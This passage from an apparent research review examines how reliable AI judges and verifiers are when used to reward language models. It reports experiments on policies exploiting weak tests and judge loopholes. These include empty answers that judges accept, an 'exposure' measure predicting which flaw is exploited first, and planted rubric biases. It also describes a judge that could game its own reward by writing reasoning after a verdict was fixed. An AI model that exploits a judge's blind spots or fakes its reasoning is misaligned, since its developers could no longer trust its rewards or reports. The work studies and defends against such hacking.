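Zhang fixed the main predictions and the criteria for judging them before the training runs. One group of models earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per problem. The other had to pass about 105 extra tests per problem instead. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training problems and the starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. Each group had five runs of 400 steps.

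The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but this made almost no difference on new problems. The models trained with the extra tests did 0.20 points better on those problems, with an upper limit of 0.75 points, half the gap Zhang had decided in advance to treat as important.

To see what the extra reward was for, Zhang then examined the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. The first classification labeled 68.84% of these genuinely wrong. But the extra tests were faulty too. Some rejected correct programs, used inputs that the problem ruled out, or accepted only one of several reasonable conventions. As Zhang identified more such cases, the share labeled wrong fell to 59.91% and then to 47.57%, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%.

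Nearly half of the apparent false positives were real false positives, but the first estimate was 21 points too high. Anyone who measures a judge's false positive rate against a stricter judge faces the same problem, because some disagreements are the stricter judge's mistakes.

The policy did not learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of its rewards that went to wrong programs didn't grow, and untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang extended the training to 800 steps with two other models and again found no growth, although for one of them a moderate rise could easily have gone undetected.

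The likely reason is that each set of tests misses different mistakes, so the policy had no general habit to learn. A program that happens to pass three weak tests for one problem is useless for the next, whereas writing "Certainly" earns a reward on every question. The models were small, however, and a more capable policy might find such a habit.

### How the studies fit together

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and reaches the same general conclusion, that the kind of error determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses. For a given kind of error, the error rate mainly affects how much performance the policy loses.

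The difference between random and repeated errors resolves some apparent contradictions between studies. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* used errors that change at random, while a study that described noisy data as "destructive" used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Those errors repeat, so training rewards mistakes the model already tends to make. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

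J doesn't fully predict the effects of even random errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, inverting the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on mathematics problems only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a rate of 30%, even though J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

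Low accuracy is still a rough warning sign. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A developer can reasonably reject a judge for low accuracy, but needs evidence beyond high accuracy to approve one.

### Which shortcuts a policy finds

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that AI verifiers for mathematics were more accurate than fixed rules on a fixed set of answers, but easier to exploit in training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) worked out which of a judge's weaknesses a policy is likely to exploit first. They studied 14 kinds of answer that contain no solution but that some judges accept.

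Their measure is exposure, the number of rewards that a pattern earns in each training step:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the policy writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts half the time is rewarded about 5 times per step. A pattern that the judge always accepts but the policy writes only 0.3% of the time is rewarded less than once per step on average, so it is the smaller danger even though the judge accepts it more easily.

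In 12 runs of the main experiments, the policy exploited a weakness in the judge. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the pattern the judge accepted most readily in only 6. Exposure predicted exploitation with a score of 0.974, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0.5 is chance. The judge's accuracy scored 0.379, which is worse than chance.

A comparison by Lyu and colleagues contradicts the objection. They trained the same policies with two judges, one of which was made by further training the other. The more accurate judge graded 97.9% of the policy's answers correctly, and the other graded 93.3% correctly. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run, because the more accurate judge accepted the relevant empty answers more often.

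Exploitation happened only on hard problems. When the judge accepts about 20% of the answers in a group, each accepted answer has an advantage of about 2. When it accepts 64%, the advantage is 0.75. A wrong answer that the judge accepts therefore affects training most on problems where right answers are rare, which are also the problems where a developer most needs a judge.

These results come from one small policy, which Lyu and colleagues first had to train to write the empty answers. It almost never wrote them on its own, and the three runs without this preparation showed no exploitation. A weakness in the judge can therefore stay harmless for a whole training run, but a developer who relies on this needs to know how the policy behaves, and can't learn that by testing the judge alone.

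Policies can also learn to exploit subtler biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a rubric-based judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. Averaging over many answers removes the noise but leaves the bias. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies exploited six of the eight biases that the researchers planted, starting between 68 and 478 steps into training.

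### Ranking answers and scoring benchmarks

A judge that only scores a benchmark doesn't change the answers it reads. If its errors are random, a model's expected score is

measured score = f + J × true score

With f at 20% and J at 0.7, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 62%, and one that is right 50% of the time scores 55%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, but the order stays the same. A larger benchmark makes up for the lost precision, so random guessing does little harm here.

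A verifier that relies on a shortcut can rank models in the wrong order if they differ in the feature the shortcut uses. The layout verifier would score a model at 100% if it always writes long, tidy answers, even if it is right only half the time. It would score a model at 40% if it is right 60% of the time but writes such answers only 40% of the time. People can correct this ranking by checking a sample of the answers, because the answers are fixed. During training, the policy's answers keep changing, so such a check soon goes out of date.

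A flawed verifier can also still be fairly useful for choosing between answers from a fixed policy. If half of the answers are right, 75% of those that the layout verifier accepts are right, the same as for the coin-flipper. But the difficulty verifier is useless for this task, because it accepts or rejects all the answers to a question together.

The danger grows when the judge is used to pick one answer from many. If only 5% of a policy's answers are right, an answer that the coin-flipper accepts is still wrong 86% of the time, however many answers the policy writes. If the judge relies on a shortcut, the search favours the wrong answers that have the most of the feature it rewards. Training has a similar effect, but it also changes the policy.

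The objection therefore holds for coin flips when many verdicts are averaged, in training as well as in scoring. It also holds for some shortcuts when the judge only ranks ordinary answers. It fails when the judge is used to reward a policy and the judge's correct verdicts rest on a feature that the policy can produce without solving the problem. The damage is greatest when that feature is already common and usually goes with wrong answers. A coin flip matters most when someone relies on a single verdict, such as the acceptance of one proof, because averaging can't make up for the error.

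## Criteria for a reliable judge

Someone who relies on a single verdict needs good grounds for trusting it. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence that the system is reliable is enough, or whether its users must also be in a position to know that the verdict is right.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend the appeal to reliability, which they call computational reliabilism. They developed it for computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check. They argue that people are justified in believing a result if the process behind it is usually right, even if nobody has checked every step. They borrow Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine, whose owner has good reason to expect a good next cup if the machine is reliable.

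Evidence that a program is reliable can come from tests, comparisons with the real world, agreement between different models, past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. The same kinds of evidence apply to AI judges. Nobody can follow all the calculations behind a verdict, and requiring people to do so would rule out good judges along with bad ones.

Computational reliabilism requires more than high accuracy. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but a tendency to be right. One of Durán's examples is a 2016 neural network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Durán still considers it unreliable, because what counts as a crime depends on law and society, and no accepted science connects crime to the shape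 of a face.

A system's reliability can also depend on where it is used. IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies computational reliabilism to teams of people and AI systems. On this account, reliability gives people "defeasible reasons" to act on an output, which later evidence can overturn.

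Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that trust requires more than accuracy. A model that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays may do well partly because the images of infected and healthy patients come from different collections, which show different amounts of space above the shoulders. Its diagnosis can therefore be right for a reason unrelated to the disease.

Vandenburgh compares such a diagnosis to a court case about a bus crash. If one company runs 80% of the buses in a city, it probably owns the bus that crashed. Yet a court should not hold it liable on that evidence alone, because the figure has no direct connection to this crash. Vandenburgh concludes that people need to know a claim is true before they stop investigating and act on it. A model can give them that knowledge only if its answers depend on the right features and would still be correct in similar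 cases.

This standard allows irrelevant information to affect a model's calculations as long as it never changes the answer. Vandenburgh imagines a model that must report whether x is 0 or 1, and also sees an irrelevant y that is 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. Here y can affect z but not the answer. Similarly, a judge may register an answer's length without harm if the length never changes its verdict. A model also doesn't have to resist every possible attack, only those likely to occur where people use it.

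The two positions overlap, since robustness is also evidence of reliability. They differ most over a shortcut that works well wherever people use the judge, which a reliabilist could accept but Vandenburgh could not.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, give another reason not to rely on error rates alone. Suppose an oncologist is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an AI system in 990, and they disagree about a patient. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the AI's answer is not necessarily better justified, because its rare errors may be very different from the oncologist's. They cite Paul Humphreys's example of Roger, who identifies cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. The kind of error matters for AI judges because a policy could learn to exploit even a rare one, such as accepting an empty answer.

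### Five criteria

The criteria below combine these positions with findings from the experiments on judges. None of the works discussed here proposes them as a set.

**Accuracy on representative cases.** Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match trustworthy labels, measured separately for correct and flawed answers. The test cases must resemble those the judge will evaluate in use. A judge must meet this criterion to be fit for the job, however good its reasons are, but it may do so by guessing or using a shortcut.

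To measure **sensitivity to planted errors**, a tester takes correct answers that the judge accepted and adds an error to each. Sensitivity is the share of these altered answers that the judge rejects, minus the share it rejects when the original answers are harmlessly reworded instead. If sensitivity is low, the judge's acceptance of an answer is weak evidence that it contains no such error. High sensitivity is evidence only about the kinds of error the tester planted, and the judge may have detected signs of the editing rather than the errors themselves.

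The number of tests matters too. A judge that catches all 30 planted errors of one kind could still miss nearly 10% of such errors. Catching all of 300 would bring that limit down to 1%. (Both figures are for 95% confidence.)

A reliable judge is stable under changes that should not matter. Testers can measure this as the share of verdicts that stay the same when they reword an answer, change its layout or swap the order of two answers. If the share is low, chance or an irrelevant feature decides some of the verdicts. A high share is not enough to show that a judge is reliable, because a judge that accepts every answer is also perfectly stable.

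The result applies to a judge together with its prompt and settings. In the audit of rule-based answer checkers, Xin found that two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of pairs of equivalent answers. Xin also counted a rejection as a fault only if the program claimed to handle that kind of answer. Testers of AI judges should likewise decide in advance which changes are harmless, since untidy layout may be irrelevant to a proof but a defect in a business letter.

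A reliable judge gives **reasons that are true and support the verdict**. This can be measured as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons meet both conditions. The rate may not reflect how the judge reached its verdicts, because a judge with a low rate may still detect the right features without reporting them, and one with a high rate may have reached its verdict first and found good reasons afterwards.

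A reliable judge's verdicts should depend on the reasons it gives. To test this for rejections, a tester can change only what the judge objected to in each answer, then measure the share of correct rejections that become acceptances. The tester subtracts the share that become acceptances after a harmless change elsewhere. Each answer must have only one fault, because the judge should still reject an answer with another fault. A small difference suggests that something other than the stated reason decided the verdict. A large difference doesn't show that the reason was good.

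When a judge accepts a solution, the tester can plant an error in a step the judge reported checking. If the judge accepts the altered step just as confidently, the reported check did not work.

### Scoring the four verifiers

The four imaginary verifiers all reach 75% accuracy on 100 correct and 100 flawed solutions. The table shows their scores on all five criteria. The scores assume that each flawed solution has one fault, that the layout verifier gives layout as its reason, and that the coin-flipper invents a fault when it rejects a solution on a coin flip.

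| Criterion | Coin-flipper | Layout verifier | Difficulty verifier | Fault-finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Sensitivity: planted errors caught, minus rejections after rewording | 67 points | 0 points | 0 points | 50 points |
| Stability: correct acceptances that survive rewriting as terse notes | 83% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Sound reasons: correct rejections that name a real fault | 67% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
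| Reasons that drive the verdict: correct rejections reversed by changing what the judge complained about, minus reversals after other changes | 67 points | 100 points | 0 points | 100 points |

The coin-flipper's last score is 67 points. It correctly rejects 75 solutions, 50 by finding the fault and 25 by flipping a coin. When the tester changes what the coin-flipper complained about, it accepts all 50 repaired solutions. It flips again for the other 25 and accepts about 12.5, which makes 62.5 reversals out of 75. A harmless change elsewhere reverses only the 12.5 that depend on a new flip. The difference is 50 out of 75.

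Judged on accuracy alone, all four verifiers would pass or all four would fail. The coin-flipper fails the stability test because its verdicts change for no reason. The layout verifier fails on sensitivity, stability and sound reasons, but gets full marks for giving its actual reasons. The difficulty verifier is perfectly stable, but it never detects a planted error, and the faults it names don't exist. The fault-finder's only weakness is missing half of the errors.

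A developer should therefore set a minimum score for each criterion instead of averaging the scores. The layout verifier reports its reasons accurately, but that doesn't make up for the errors it misses.

### Turning the criteria into rewards

The usual outcome reward is already based on accuracy. Developers can train for sensitivity and stability by adding edited answers to the training data. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind with a method called Crome, described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They trained reward models on labelled pairs, without reinforcement learning or written reasons.

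Crome starts with a question and its answers. A language model lists the qualities that should decide which answer is better, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then makes two kinds of training pair:

- In a causal pair, the language model rewrites an answer to make one quality better or worse. It might change the boiling point of water at sea level from 100°C to 90°C, for example. The label says which version is better.
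- In a neutral pair, two answers appear with an unrelated question, such as one about tax law. Neither answer is now relevant, so the label is a tie, whatever their differences in style.

The training loss depends on d, the score of one answer minus the score of the other:

loss for a pair with a better answer = −log σ(d), where d is the better answer's score minus the worse one's

loss for a tie = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

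Here σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Both losses are 0.69 when the scores are equal. When the better answer scores 2 higher, the loss for an ordinary pair falls to 0.13. The same gap raises the loss for a tie to 1.13. Training therefore pushes apart the scores of answers that differ in quality and pulls the scores of tied answers together.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. On the RewardBench benchmark, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two answers was 81.2% accurate with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. Most of the gain over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. Crome was sometimes worse on conversation. For instance, a Qwen model scored 61.7% on the difficult chat questions with Crome and 64.8% with RRM.

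Crome was also tested on reWordBench, which makes harmless changes to benchmark questions and answers, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome did best on 21 of the 23 kinds of change, but its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on the unchanged benchmark, compared with a fall of 21.5% for RRM. So Crome made the model more accurate overall but only slightly more stable.

Causal and neutral pairs together worked better than causal pairs alone, which supports treating sensitivity and stability as separate aims. Neutral pairs with an unrelated question did best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best neutral pairs were those in which the language model rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content but kept the worse answer's style. These pairs seem closer to what a judge needs, because a judge must ignore style even when both answers are relevant.

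Reinforcement learning could use a similar idea by giving the judge a reward of 1 only if it reaches the right verdict on a correct solution, a copy with a planted error and a harmless rewording. The verifiers that rely on layout or difficulty would earn nothing, because they give all three versions the same verdict. A judge that flips a coin would earn the reward one time in eight, instead of one time in two when rewarded for a single verdict.

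Rewarding a judge only when it is right about all three versions of a solution would strengthen the incentive to check. Suppose 30% of attempts use real checking, which is right 90% of the time on each version, and the rest are coin flips. If errors on the three versions are independent, the average advantage of checking in GRPO rises from 0.58 with a single version to 0.92 with all three. J1's consistency reward applies the same principle to the order of answers.

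Developers already reward sound reasons, through meta-verification or comparison with reference reasons. They can also reward reasons that affect the outcome, as Yu and colleagues did with models that solve puzzles. To save computation, they measured the effect of cutting the reasoning short at every tenth of its length instead of after every token. The reward did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the model's accuracy started near zero, because it gives no information about how to solve them. Presumably, a judge that can't find errors would also need more than this reward.

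### Problems with the proposal

A judge can learn to satisfy any criterion that a developer uses as a reward. If the planted errors are mostly wrong signs, it may learn to look only for wrong signs. If the reward measures how much the written reasoning affects the verdict, a judge could decide at once but write as if it were undecided until its last sentence. In a related failure, a judge's verdicts began to contradict its reasons when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons.

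The best protection is to keep some tests out of training, with kinds of error and authors that differ from those in the training tests. A grader other than the one that supplied the reward should also assess the judge's reasons. Shao and colleagues started their proof-writing model from a copy of their verifier, so the two models may share blind spots. This is a good reason to plant errors written by other models or people.

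Collecting reasons from experts is expensive, and Wang and colleagues accept that this limits their method. But they argue that asking annotators for reasons is already good practice, because it makes them compare the answers more carefully, and that organising the reasons into separate points adds little work.

Grading reasons during training is also expensive. Lai and colleagues found Gemini 3 Pro too expensive to use throughout training, so they used the open model gpt-oss-120b instead. The two models' decisions agreed fairly well, with F1 scores from 0.84 to 0.91 on three benchmarks. Yet when gpt-oss-120b judged answers itself, 37.9% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had reasons that didn't match the reference. As in AdvancedMathBench, the model was apparently better at comparing reasons with a reference than at finding them.

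Tests of sensitivity and stability can require much less expert work, at least where the tester can be sure what an edit does. Changing 17 to 18 in a correct final answer makes it wrong, so no expert has to label the result. Essays are harder, because a small change may make an essay worse in one respect and better in another. It makes sense to use automatic edits wherever they are reliable and save experts' time for checking reasons.

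Grading a judge on whether its reasons match reference reasons can also penalise it for finding a different but equally good reason. The criterion for sound reasons avoids this by requiring only that the judge's claims be true and support its verdict, but the grader must then evaluate the claims itself. For matters of taste, people may disagree about what supports a verdict, and the result should include how often they disagree.

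Finally, a judge that is better than its graders will appear to make mistakes. If 5% of the graders' labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 95%, while one that reproduces the graders' errors scores 100%. Huang and colleagues found this happening with proofs when they reread GPT-5's apparently mistaken rejections.

Experts should review cases where the judge and the labels disagree, along with a random sample of cases where they agree, since the judge and the label may both be wrong. Reviewing only the disagreements would favor the judge, because it could raise the judge's measured accuracy but never lower it.

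### Matching the criteria to the use

Few uses require a judge to meet all five criteria. To rank ordinary answers, a judge needs to be accurate on each model's answers and stable under changes in features that distinguish one model's answers from another's, such as length. It doesn't need to give good written reasons, so a scalar reward model could qualify. Computational reliabilism seems right about this use, because a dependable shortcut does little harm when the answers aren't adapted to it.

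A judge that rewards a policy has to meet more criteria. The policy may learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts, so the judge's sensitivity to errors matters more than its average accuracy. The tests should include empty answers and planted errors that the policy could make. The developer also has to repeat the tests during training, as the policy's answers change. Sound reasons are useful evidence of a judge's reliability, though a judge that detects errors without explaining them could still be a good source of reward.

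If people use the reasons to correct their work, those reasons must be sound and must also be what drove the verdict.

Certifying a single proof is the most demanding use, and Vandenburgh's standard fits it best. The user wants to stop checking, and good average performance isn't enough to show that this particular proof is valid. In the earlier example, only 5% of the proofs are valid. For nine out of ten accepted proofs to be valid, the verifier must accept at most about 0.56% of the invalid ones. To establish this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 540 representative invalid proofs, and the verifier would have to reject every one.

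Even then, one acceptance in ten could be wrong. A user who needs more certainty should have an expert check the decisive steps. If only the truth of the theorem matters, they can instead use a formal proof, provided someone has confirmed that its formal statement matches the theorem.
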